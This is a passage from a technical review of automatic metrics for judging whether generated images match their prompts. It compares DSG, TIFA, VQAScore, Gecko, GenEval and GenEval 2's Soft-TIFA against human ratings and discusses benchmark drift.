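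The three generators scored between 78% and 82% on DSG-1k when PaLI answered the questions and between 57% and 65% when people did, an average gap of 19 points. By a rough calculation, about 8 of those points come from the 200 prompts from real users, which are full of phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k". On these prompts, the pictures passed 88% of the questions with PaLI answering and 45% with people answering. Counting prompts contribute only 2 or 3 points, mainly because there are half as many of them. So a large part of the gap comes from prompts on which people's answers are themselves an unreliable standard, although PaLI's tendency to say "yes" probably contributes there too.

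PaLI ranked the generators in the same overall order as people did, with Imagen first, MUSE close behind and Stable Diffusion last. They agreed less on some kinds of prompt. On the absurd scenes, PaLI's answers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen the same score, 85.1%, while people's answers put Imagen almost 10 points ahead. On counting prompts, PaLI ranked MUSE first and people ranked it last, though the differences were only two or three points. Cho and colleagues consider VQA models good enough to compare generators and check concrete features, but not to judge the difficult details, for which they recommend human evaluation.

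Prompts made of relations got the lowest scores by far, between 33% and 40% from PaLI and between 25% and 31% from people. These scores also need careful interpretation because each prompt makes several statements about a few objects, such as "person has face. person wear shirt". Under the dependency rule, one missing person probably makes the image fail many questions at once.

### Two different results for TIFA

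Cho and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings of whole images, using the same 800 pictures as the TIFA study. Their released code prints these Spearman coefficients:

| VQA model | TIFA's questions | DSG's questions |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 0.352 | 0.463 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.442 |
| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.571 |

DSG's questions did clearly better with two of the models and slightly worse with InstructBLIP. Ignoring the dependencies barely changes DSG's coefficients, so the improvement must come mainly from the questions themselves or from the yes/no format. The improvement also varied with the prompts. With PaLI, DSG's coefficient was 0.53 on photo captions, against 0.30 for TIFA, but on DrawBench, a set of prompts that test composition, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.59 to 0.56. For DSG with PaLI, the best combination, the paper's text gives 0.563, while one of its tables and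 the code give 0.571, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

The drop from the original 0.60 to 0.352 for TIFA with mPLUG is harder to explain. Kendall's tau fell as well, from 0.47 to 0.26, so the choice of statistic is not responsible. (One version of the paper by Cho and colleagues has a Spearman coefficient of 0.390 here, with the same tau, which still leaves most of the gap.)

The new human ratings come from different people, with five ratings per image instead of two, and Cho and colleagues report that the new raters agreed with one another more closely. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, which by itself should have raised the correlation. So if the ratings are the cause, the new raters must have judged the images by somewhat different standards.

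The VQA model may also differ, but this is less likely. Both studies call it mPLUG-large, although Cho and colleagues at one point cite the paper on a later model, mPLUG-Owl. A different version of mPLUG could not explain the whole pattern, because the results seem to be lower with all three VQA models. TIFA's questions reached at most 0.46 with any of them, while in the original study even the weakest model, ViLT, reached 0.49.

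Another possible cause is the handling of the questions and answers. Hu and colleagues had to rewrite their question generator after OpenAI withdrew the model it used, and they note that new questions come out slightly different. But the original questions are still available for download, so a later study need not generate new ones. Scoring multiple-choice answers leaves more room for error. A program that required the VQA model's free answer to match a listed choice word for word would reject many correct answers. That would lower TIFA's results with every VQA model without affecting DSG's yes/no questions. The published code description for DSG shows only the check for "yes", so this explanation remains a conjecture, as does the idea that the new raters had different standards.

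Both sets of TIFA160 ratings are still in use. Lin and colleagues used the newer set to test VQAScore, and *CROC* (2025), a study of how robust these metrics are, lists correlations with each set separately. Wiles and colleagues warn that relying on one way of collecting ratings can mislead researchers about which metric is better. The original 0.60 for TIFA and the 0.57 for DSG come from different raters, so comparing them cannot show which method follows human judgment more closely.

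## VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

With TIFA and DSG, any mistake in the generated questions carries over into the score. Lin and colleagues' VQAScore avoids this by putting the whole prompt into one fixed question and using the probability that the model answers "yes" as the score.

### From prompt to probability

For the prompt "three white cups to the left of a red teapot", the VLM receives the picture and this question:

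*Does this figure show "three white cups to the left of a red teapot"? Please answer yes or no.*

With i for the image, t for the prompt and q(t) for the question built from the prompt, the score is:

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

The vertical bar means "given". The VLM does not have to write out an answer, so scoring a picture takes a single pass. The released code also multiplies the score by the probability that the answer ends after "Yes", but Lin and colleagues found that this makes little difference.

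The next table shows how the score might look for five pictures. All the figures are invented.

| Picture | Yes-probability | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Three white cups to the left of a red teapot | 0.92 | yes |
| Four white cups to the left of a red teapot | 0.71 | yes |
| Three white cups to the right of a red teapot | 0.71 | yes |
| Three red cups to the left of a white teapot | 0.55 | yes |
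| Three white cups and no teapot | 0.08 | no |

With only yes-or-no answers, the first four pictures would tie, because the model favors "yes" for the correct picture and three of the wrong ones. The probabilities still rank the correct picture first. A bias toward "yes" therefore does less harm to a ranking based on probabilities, as long as wrong pictures get lower probabilities than right ones.

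A developer cannot tell from the score what is wrong with a picture. Two of the pictures get 0.71, although one has the wrong count and the other has the wrong position. With DSG, the developer could look up which question failed. A better judge might score both pictures close to 0, because the correct answer for each is "no".

### Winoground: the same words in a different order

Lin and colleagues first tested VQAScore on Winoground, a 2022 benchmark of 400 items. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption reads "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", and its partner swaps "happily" and "angrily". A judge that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two captions. The images are stock images, so the benchmark tests how well a judge handles composition, but not how well it handles the typical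 faults of generated images.

Suppose image A belongs with caption a, and image B with caption b. The judge scores all four combinations, and the benchmark then makes four comparisons:

- For image A, caption a must score higher than caption b.
- For image B, caption b must score higher than caption a.
- For caption a, image A must score higher than image B.
- For caption b, image B must score higher than image A.

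The text score is the share of items that pass both comparisons between captions, and the image score is the share that pass both comparisons between images. The group score is the share that pass all four, which requires both matching pairs to score higher than both mismatched pairs. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, 4 of which meet this condition, so the group score expected by chance is 16.7%.

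| Method | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4 Vision, asked to write down a score | 44.5 | 49.0 | 36.3 |
| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

CLIP-FlanT5 is a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained for this purpose, and LLaVA-1.5 is an open VLM. When both methods used LLaVA-1.5 as the backbone, VQAScore's group score was almost twice DSG's. CLIPScore did worse than chance, probably because its errors are systematic. An item fails if the same image scores higher with both captions.

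The image score is the closest to the task of judging generated pictures because it compares two images for one prompt. VQAScore's image score was 57.5, so it failed more than four items in ten, while people failed about one in nine.

VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 had group scores of 59.4 on items about attributes, 57.3 on spatial relations and 54.9 on counting, compared with 13.0, 8.5 and 7.8 for CLIPScore. Because both captions in an item contain the same words, a counting item typically tests whether the judge can match numbers to objects. For example, "three white and two brown eggs" might be paired with two white and three brown ones. The judge can get this right by identifying which colour is more common, which would not help it tell three cups from four.

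The wording of the question matters more for some backbones than for others. Across 16 wordings, the group score ranged from 40.8 to 46.5 with CLIP-FlanT5 and from 18.2 to 35.0 with LLaVA-1.5. Changing the answer word had a larger effect. When the question asked for "correct" or "wrong" and the score was the probability of "Correct", CLIP-FlanT5 fell from 46.0 to 18.0, probably because its training data contained many questions with the answer "yes" and few with the answer "correct". The score therefore depends partly on which answer words the model tends to produce.

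### The CLIP-FlanT5 backbone

LLaVA-1.5 connects CLIP's image encoder to Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Llama-2 is a decoder-only model, so how it processes each part of its input depends only on that part and what comes before it. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes before the question. The model can therefore use the image when it processes the question, but it processes the image the same way whatever the question is.

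Lin and colleagues considered this a weakness, because people look at a scene differently depending on what they want to find out. They therefore replaced Llama-2 with FlanT5, a Google language model with an encoder, in which every element can draw on every other, and a decoder, which writes the answer. With the question about the cups and the teapot, the encoder can use the words "three", "white" and "left" to adjust how it represents each part of the image. Lin and colleagues otherwise followed LLaVA-1.5's recipe, with the same image encoder, 558,000 captioned images for the first stage of training and 665,000 public VQA examples for the second.

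FlanT5 clearly did better than Llama-2. With 11 billion parameters, it had a group score of 46.0 on Winoground, against 29.8 for Llama-2 with 13 billion. Even with 3 billion parameters, FlanT5 scored 34.8.

The language models also differ in their earlier training, so these results do not show that two-way attention was the cause. FlanT5 had already learned from more than 400 language datasets, many with difficult questions and answers, and Lin and colleagues say that this probably helped too. But using FlanT5 is not enough to make a VLM a good judge. InstructBLIP also uses the 11-billion-parameter version and scored only 28.5, slightly less than LLaVA-1.5. It differs from CLIP-FlanT5 in its training data and in how it passes the image to the language model.

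Training on VQA examples affected the group score more than the choice of language model did. After the first training stage, which used only captions, the large FlanT5 scored 11.0 and the large Llama-2 scored 0.8. Adding the VQA examples raised these scores to 46.0 and 29.8.

### The case against decomposition

Lin and colleagues argue that decomposed scores fail on complex prompts partly because the questions are poor. For the caption about the happy person on the phone, DSG's questions include "is the someone happy?", "is there another person?" and "is there a phone?". A picture with the two emotions swapped would pass all three.

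*GenAI-Bench* (2024), a follow-up study, gives further examples. For a prompt about a boy in a red jumper who is taller than a boy in a white T-shirt, DSG generated a question about whether the boy in the red jumper was wearing a red jumper. For a prompt in which nobody wears a red shirt, it generated "Are the shirts red?" and treated "yes" as the right answer, as it does for every question.

These examples show how decomposition can fail but not how often it does. Cho and colleagues found that DSG's questions covered everything in the 30 prompts they checked, but those prompts came from the TIFA set, which has fewer prompts with several people or objects of the same kind.

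Lin and colleagues also object that the VQA model answers "yes" too often. On Winoground, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no". If nearly every question gets a "yes", matching and mismatched pairs get the same score.

This second problem comes from using hard yes/no answers, and a method can avoid it without giving up decomposition. Lin and colleagues tested the two choices separately, with CLIP-FlanT5 as the backbone throughout. The table gives the group scores on Winoground:

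| Questions | Hard yes/no answers | Yes-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question about the whole prompt | 15.3 | 46.0 |

Using probabilities instead of hard answers roughly tripled the score for both kinds of question. DSG's questions with probabilities did much better than the single question with hard answers. The usual comparison between VQAScore and DSG changes both the questions and the way answers are scored, so it makes decomposition look worse than it is. But the single question still led by almost 18 points when both methods used probabilities.

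Winoground also penalizes yes/no answers especially heavily because a tie counts as a failure. With one answer per pair, an item passes only if the answer is "yes" for both matching pairs and "no" for both mismatched ones. Coin tosses would pass 1 item in 16 on average, or about 6%. The 15.3 in the table is therefore better than random yes/no answers, but below the 16.7 expected from random graded scores.

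Wiles and colleagues showed that a better decomposed score could match VQAScore. Their metric, Gecko, changes TIFA's approach in three ways. A language model marks every word in the prompt that needs checking and writes a question for each, so that the questions cover the whole prompt. A second model removes questions that the prompt does not support. Finally, the score uses the probability the VQA model assigns to the expected answer, compared with the alternatives.

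Wiles and colleagues added these changes to TIFA one at a time and measured how well its scores correlated with five-point human ratings. On one set of 1,000 prompts, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with graded answers and to 0.51 with the filter. On a second set, it rose from 0.32 to 0.33, 0.37 and 0.48. The filter brought the largest gain both times. This supports Lin and colleagues' complaint about poor questions but also shows that a program can remove many of them.

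When both methods used Google's VLM Gemini Flash as their backbone, Gecko agreed with people more closely than VQAScore in seven of eight comparisons. Gecko's Spearman correlation with the five-point ratings was 0.58 on the first set and 0.59 on the second, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for VQAScore. The largest difference was 0.56 to 0.49, on ratings that people gave by answering separate questions about each picture, which is similar to how Gecko works. VQAScore did slightly better in one test of choosing between two pictures, at 73.1% to 72.2%.

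Gecko's small lead is consistent with VQAScore's large lead on Winoground, because the two tests measure different things. The two images in a Winoground item usually contain the same objects and attributes, so a decomposed score depends on the few questions about how these are combined. In ordinary generated images, an object may be missing or have the wrong colour, and separate questions can detect that.

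### GenAI-Bench and agreement with people

The same line of work produced GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts and human ratings, because older sets contained few complex prompts. Two professional graphic designers wrote its 1,600 prompts, with some help from ChatGPT. The researchers labelled each prompt with every skill it requires. About half need only "basic" skills, such as attributes, scenes and relations. The rest also need "advanced" ones: counting, comparison, negation, statements about every member of a group, and differentiation (telling apart objects of the same kind).

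Six generators each produced one image per prompt, and three people rated each image, for a total of 28,800 ratings. DALL-E 3 scored highest, averaging 4.3 out of 5 on basic prompts and 3.4 on advanced ones.

The next table compares VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 as its backbone, with other metrics on these ratings and on TIFA160.

| Metric | TIFA160: pairwise accuracy | TIFA160: Pearson | GenAI-Bench: pairwise accuracy | GenAI-Bench: Pearson |
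|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 71.2% | 0.66 | 64.1% | 0.50 |
| DSG | 61.4% | 0.49 | 54.6% | 0.29 |
| ImageReward | 67.3% | 0.62 | 56.6% | 0.35 |
| PickScore | 59.4% | 0.40 | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 55.8% | 0.30 | 50.8% | 0.16 |

VQAScore led on both sets. The study lists DSG's backbone on GenAI-Bench as CLIP-FlanT5 in one place and LLaVA-1.5 in another, but VQAScore was well ahead with either model (it scored 61.7% with LLaVA-1.5). DSG used hard yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of decomposition.

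VQAScore's lead over other metrics also makes it look more reliable than it is. Its pairwise accuracy on GenAI-Bench was 64.1%, which is moderate given that the weakest metric in the study reached 49.6%. On basic prompts, its accuracy was 63.8% for attributes and 64.5% for spatial relations. It was 59.2% for prompts with counting.

The researchers examined images where VQAScore differed from human judgments and found three kinds of failure. The score was reasonable for small counts but not for larger ones. It did not account for small details. It was also wrong on some ambiguous wording, for example treating "two shoes" as two pairs, or "left" as a swan's left when the prompt meant the viewer's left.

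On prompts with negation, average VQAScores ranged only from 0.49 to 0.52 across the six generators. The average human ratings were also close together, between 2.9 and 3.0, so these prompts are a weak test of whether VQAScore can rank generators. But averages near 0.5 for all six suggest that the backbone often could not determine whether the image matched the prompt.

### Newer backbones

VQAScore works with any VLM that provides the probabilities of its answers. GPT-4 Vision did not provide them when Lin and colleagues ran their tests, so it had to write down a score instead. Its successor GPT-4o does, and the researchers' package, *t2v metrics*, offers it as a backbone. In the *GenAI-Bench* tests, using GPT-4o raised VQAScore's pairwise accuracy from 63.7% to 69.2% on basic prompts, from 59.6% to 66.2% on advanced ones, and from 59.2% to 64.0% on counting.

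OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design, but its earlier GPT models were decoder-only, like Llama-2. If GPT-4o is too, a judge can outperform CLIP-FlanT5 without two-way attention. GPT-4o is probably much larger than CLIP-FlanT5 and had far more training data, so two-way attention may still help when model size and training data are equal.

A judge that agrees better with people on single pictures may still fail to separate generators of similar quality. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator of the same name, checked three metrics against human comparisons. CLIP ranked the generators wrongly in most cases. VQAScore with Gemini 1.5 Pro as its backbone matched the human ratings 80% of the time, and Gecko 73.3%. Gecko used PaLI, a weaker backbone, which may explain the difference.

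VQAScore and Gecko agreed about 72% of the time, and when they agreed, they matched human judgments in 94.4% of cases. It follows that VQAScore was right only about 43% of the time when they disagreed. Agreement between the two methods was therefore much better evidence than either score alone.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, ran into the limits of CLIP-FlanT5 as a judge. They trained 27 generators that were nearly identical except for the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors, and how they used its output. They found that CLIP-FlanT5 did not separate similar generators well enough and switched to GPT-4o. The table shows the average scores of four of their generators on GenAI-Bench prompts:

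| Generator's text encoder | VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | VQAScore with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.761 | 0.622 |
| T5 | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-based model, simple average of its layers | 0.809 | 0.774 |
| Gemma-based model, normalised average of its layers | 0.801 | 0.789 |

The gap between the generators with CLIP and T5 was 0.034 with the original backbone and 0.119 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores varied by only about 0.004 between repeated runs, so random variation cannot account for the larger gap. Multiplying every score by a constant would also widen the gap, so a wider gap alone does not show that GPT-4o is a better judge. However, the two backbones' scores also put the last two generators in different orders, which multiplying by a constant could not cause. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's scores were closer to the quality people perceive, and its higher agreement with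 the GenAI-Bench ratings makes this plausible.

Changing the judge's backbone lowered the VQAScore of the generator with CLIP as its text encoder by 0.139, about four times the gap between it and the T5 generator under the original backbone. VQAScores from different backbones are therefore not comparable, even with the same question and prompts.

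## GenEval and GenEval 2: a judge that fell behind the images

TIFA, DSG and VQAScore all work by asking a VLM questions. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, instead uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it. GenEval became a standard test for new image generators. Papers often reported gains of two or three points on it, but by 2025 its scores for the newest generators were off by far more than that.

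### An object detector as the judge

GenEval has 553 prompts, all built from short templates. They cover six tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | Whether the detector finds it |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a dog | Whether the detector finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three cups | The number of boxes |
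| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red bus | The colour that CLIP chooses |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog below a bench | The centres of the two boxes |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a white cup and a red bus | The colour that CLIP chooses for each object |

The detector was trained on COCO, the collection of photographs that also supplied half of TIFA's prompts. COCO's labels cover 80 kinds of object, and GenEval's prompts use only those. Teapots are not among them, so GenEval could not check "three white cups to the left of a red teapot". GenEval's prompts also never combine a count with a colour or a position.

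The detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally ignores boxes below 0.3, but for counting it ignores those below 0.9, because the detector tended to draw too many doubtful boxes around groups of similar objects. The stricter threshold raised agreement with people from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A picture of four cups should fail a prompt that asks for three, but it can pass if one cup partly hides another and the detector merges the two into one box.

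GenEval checks colour with CLIP, which is poor at matching colours to objects, so it gives CLIP one object at a time. It cuts out the object's box, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose between captions such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a white cup". On the attribute-binding prompts, kappa was 0.01 with the whole picture and 0.49 with the isolated object.

A picture scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. A picture with one cup too many therefore scores 0, whereas TIFA would deduct only a fraction. The benchmark averages the pictures' scores within each task and then across the six tasks.

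### The suitcase under the table

GenEval checks a position by comparing the centres of the two objects' boxes. One centre must be far enough above, below or beside the other, and the required distance grows with the size of the boxes. This works for a lamp hanging over a table, because the two boxes are well apart.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that GenEval's position rule fails for "suitcase under a table". The table's box runs from the floor to the tabletop, so it includes the space between the legs, where the suitcase stands. Suppose the table is 100 units high and the suitcase 50. Their centres are then 50 and 25 units above the floor, or 25 apart. If the rule required a gap of at least a fifth of the combined height, or 30 units, the judge would count neither object as below the other and would reject a correct picture.

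People judge such a picture as a three-dimensional scene, while the box rule covers only the flat image. Kamath and colleagues told their raters to accept one object as "above" another if it is higher either in the scene or on the flat image. Raters were also told to accept a view from overhead, in which a couch below a cup may appear behind it.

### Agreement at release

*GenEval* tested its judge by collecting five ratings for each of 1,200 images. Of these, 400 came from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and 400 were real images from the web. The judge agreed with the raters 83% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five raters agreed, the judge matched them 91% of the time.

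CLIPScore reached 80% when the researchers turned it into a yes-or-no verdict using the best cut-off for each task. GenEval's overall lead was therefore small, but it led by 22 points on counting.

The judge was known to make mistakes on objects with holes, where background showing through could cause errors in the colour check, and on simple drawings such as clip art, because the detector had learned mostly from photographs. These mistakes seemed occasional at the time, but the human test covered only images from that period, and the researchers had also used those images to choose the 0.9 threshold for counting.

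### The audit of 2025

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a new comparison of GenEval with human judgments. Eight generators each produced one picture for each of the 553 prompts. Six of them, which had been trained on longer descriptions, also produced pictures from prompts that a language model had expanded from a few words into a detailed paragraph. Three people judged each picture against the original prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority vote decided the label. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

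The table shows the percentage of pictures judged correct. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, for the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap, rounded | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
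| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 18 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap between a fixed judge and human judgment "benchmark drift". Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images cancel out in these average scores, so the share of images that GenEval misjudged may well be larger than the gap.

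The errors also changed the ranking. With the original prompts, people put Gemini first, while GenEval put it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures and at least 94.8% of those from Flux.1-dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image. That left only three to five points to gain, but GenEval's scores of 80 to 87 suggested much more room for improvement. Gemini fell 18 points short of a perfect GenEval score, mostly because of the judge's errors. A developer could have recovered the points lost to those errors only by making pictures that were easier for the detector to recognise.

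The original study complicates the claim that GenEval once matched people closely. Its raters gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 57% and IF-XL 72%, while GenEval gave them 50% and 61%, already 7 and 11 points lower. The audit's raters gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 42.5%, but they answered yes or no, whereas the original raters used a four-point scale, and the pictures also differed. The size of any one gap therefore depends on who does the rating and how. The widening of the gap within the audit is better evidence of drift, because everyone there answered the same question.

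### Why better pictures confused the detector

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in the pictures. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. Given the prompt "a dining table", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew one that the detector recognised with a confidence of 0.91. Bagel drew an equally correct table, but the detector labelled it a bench. Toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds. When Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush in the air above a bus, the detector labelled it a bird.

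Such errors make GenEval too strict, because a picture fails when the detector cannot find an object. The VQA models in the DSG study were too lenient, because they answered "yes" too often. The old detector did better on images from older generators, perhaps because those images were closer to the photographs it was trained on.

### GenEval after the audit

Developers still report GenEval scores. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.83, below Qwen-Image at 0.87 and level with FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a small open model. The low score is weak evidence that Nano Banana Pro follows prompts less well, because GenEval underrated an earlier model in the same line, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana), more than any other generator in the audit.

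*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the generator Qwen-Image-2512 in two ways. GenEval's judge gave it 0.747, while a Gemini model that checked the atoms one by one accepted 95.3% of them. The second figure should be higher, because a picture is correct only if all its atoms are. But GenEval's prompts have only one to four atoms each, so if errors were independent, 95.3% of atoms would correspond to nearly 90% of pictures. That is about 15 points above the GenEval judge's score, a gap similar to those in the audit, although Gemini may have been too lenient.

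*LLaDA-Image* (2026) groups GenEval with "legacy" benchmarks whose scores are increasingly saturated and whose rankings can differ substantially from human preference rankings. The audit is stronger evidence against GenEval than that difference, because the audit's raters judged faithfulness to the prompt separately from image quality.

### GenEval 2: more atoms per prompt

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of atoms from three to ten. Each prompt comes from a template that uses "and" or a relation to join up to three objects, each with an optional count and attribute. The vocabulary has 40 objects (half from outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), counts from two to seven, six spatial relations and three verbs ("chasing", "jumping over" and "playing with"). The template does not include negation.

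The prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten atoms. The words "a" and "and" do not count. "Three white cups to the left of a red teapot" would have six by the same rules, though cups and teapots are not in the vocabulary.

In the human study, annotators marked each atom as right or wrong for half of the prompts. Each image had a single annotator, because all three annotators in a pilot had agreed on 91% of items. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

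Most of this difference comes from requiring every atom in a prompt to be right. If each atom had an 85.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, 62% of three-atom prompts and 20% of ten-atom prompts would be fully correct. The average over all eight lengths would be 38%, close to what people found.

The longest prompts are harder than this calculation suggests. With the original prompts, Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right. At that rate, 18% of its pictures for ten-atom prompts should have been entirely correct, but only 4% were, or 2 out of 50. Long prompts contain more of the elements that generators tend to get wrong. Gemini drew 99% of the objects correctly, but only about 70% of the counts and spatial relations.

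### Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 uses a VQA model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as its judge, with a scoring method called Soft-TIFA. Like TIFA, Soft-TIFA uses separate questions, but they come from templates, so every atom gets exactly one and no language model can omit or invent part of the prompt. Each question contributes a probability, as in VQAScore, instead of a right or wrong answer.

The probability is the one that the VQA model gives to the expected answer. That answer is "yes" for questions such as "Are there any cows in the image?", but a number for counts and the name of a colour for colours. With p₁ to p_N for the probabilities of the N atoms, there are two ways to combine them:

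Arithmetic mean: Soft-TIFA_AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean: Soft-TIFA_GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the picture with four white cups gets 0.95 for each of the five correct atoms and 0.2 for the count. The arithmetic mean is 4.95/6, or 0.83. The product of the six probabilities is 0.155, and its sixth root, the geometric mean, is 0.73. If the VQA model gave the count 0.0001 instead, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.79, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.21.

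Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate the share of correct atoms and the geometric mean to estimate the share of fully correct pictures. In their example, Flux.1-dev got both counts wrong for the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The VQA model gave each of the two correct numbers a probability below one in ten million and the other five answers about 0.99. The arithmetic mean of these seven probabilities was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

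### Agreement in ranking pictures

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, counting an image as a match only if people had marked every atom as correct. With Qwen3-VL as the backbone, Soft-TIFA scored 94.5% with the geometric mean and 93.0% with the arithmetic mean, while VQAScore scored 92.4% and TIFA scored 91.6%.

Most of the lead over VQAScore came from pictures generated from rewritten prompts, where the AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 90.5% for VQAScore. For the original prompts, the figures were 94.2% and 93.5%. The pictures came from eight generators of very different quality and from prompts of very different length. It is fairly easy to tell a good picture for a three-atom prompt from a poor one for a ten-atom prompt, which probably raised the AUROC for every method. These figures do not measure how well a judge chooses among several pictures for the same prompt.

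The advantage of separate questions also depends on the backbone:

| Backbone | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 87.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 88.1 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 92.4 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 86.6 | 90.6 |

With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead. Kamath and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4o's probabilities represent. They also advise against using closed models as judges, because their owners can change or withdraw them, and others then cannot reproduce the results.

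### Does Soft-TIFA resist drift?

To test whether VLMs, like detectors, can become less reliable on newer images, Kamath and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each of the eight generators, using the three Qwen backbones. With VQAScore, each backbone agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself, but agreement declined as the generators got newer. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. The researchers suggest that a question about a single atom may be easier to answer when the picture looks unfamiliar.

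The fall may also be partly due to newer generators making subtler mistakes. A wrong picture from a good generator may contain only one wrong atom in ten, which any judge would find hard to spot. But subtler mistakes alone would not explain why the fall began at a different point for each backbone, after that backbone's release.

The evidence that Soft-TIFA resists drift is more limited than the evidence that VQAScore drifts. It comes from three backbones in one model family, and only the two older ones had newer generators to judge. All eight generators came out before Qwen3-VL, the backbone that GenEval 2 uses, so the test could not show how well Qwen3-VL judges images from newer generators. Kamath and colleagues say that Soft-TIFA may drift like VQAScore over a longer period, and that replacing detectors with VQA models does not solve the problem.

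### Scores that are too high, except on verbs

The AUROC ignores the level of the scores. The next table therefore compares Soft-TIFA with people for four of the generators, using the original prompts:

| Generator | Atoms right, people | Arithmetic mean | Whole prompts right, people | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
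| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

For the recent generators, the arithmetic mean is close to the share of atoms that people accepted. The geometric mean is higher than the share of whole prompts that people accepted for all eight generators in the study. For Gemini, it is 13.6 points too high, an error nearly as large as that of the old GenEval, which was 17.7 points too low.

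The formula is part of the reason. People give no credit to a picture with one wrong atom, but the geometric mean always gives some. If the VQA model gives the wrong atom the same tiny probability as the number of bicycles in the example above and every other atom 0.99, the picture still scores about 0.10 with seven atoms and 0.19 with ten. The score is much higher when the model is less certain of the error, as with the 0.73 for the four cups. Errors that VQA models miss may also contribute. But Gemini's arithmetic mean was slightly below the human figure, so the judge was not too lenient on atoms overall.

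Soft-TIFA was much too strict on verbs. Across Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people accepted an average of 65.0% of the verbs, while Soft-TIFA gave them an average score of 31.4. Whether one animal is chasing another or just running behind it is partly a matter of interpretation, but Kamath and colleagues treat the gap between the two scores as a weakness of the VQA model. If a generator got better at drawing such actions, its score might not rise much.

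### Newer scores on GenEval 2

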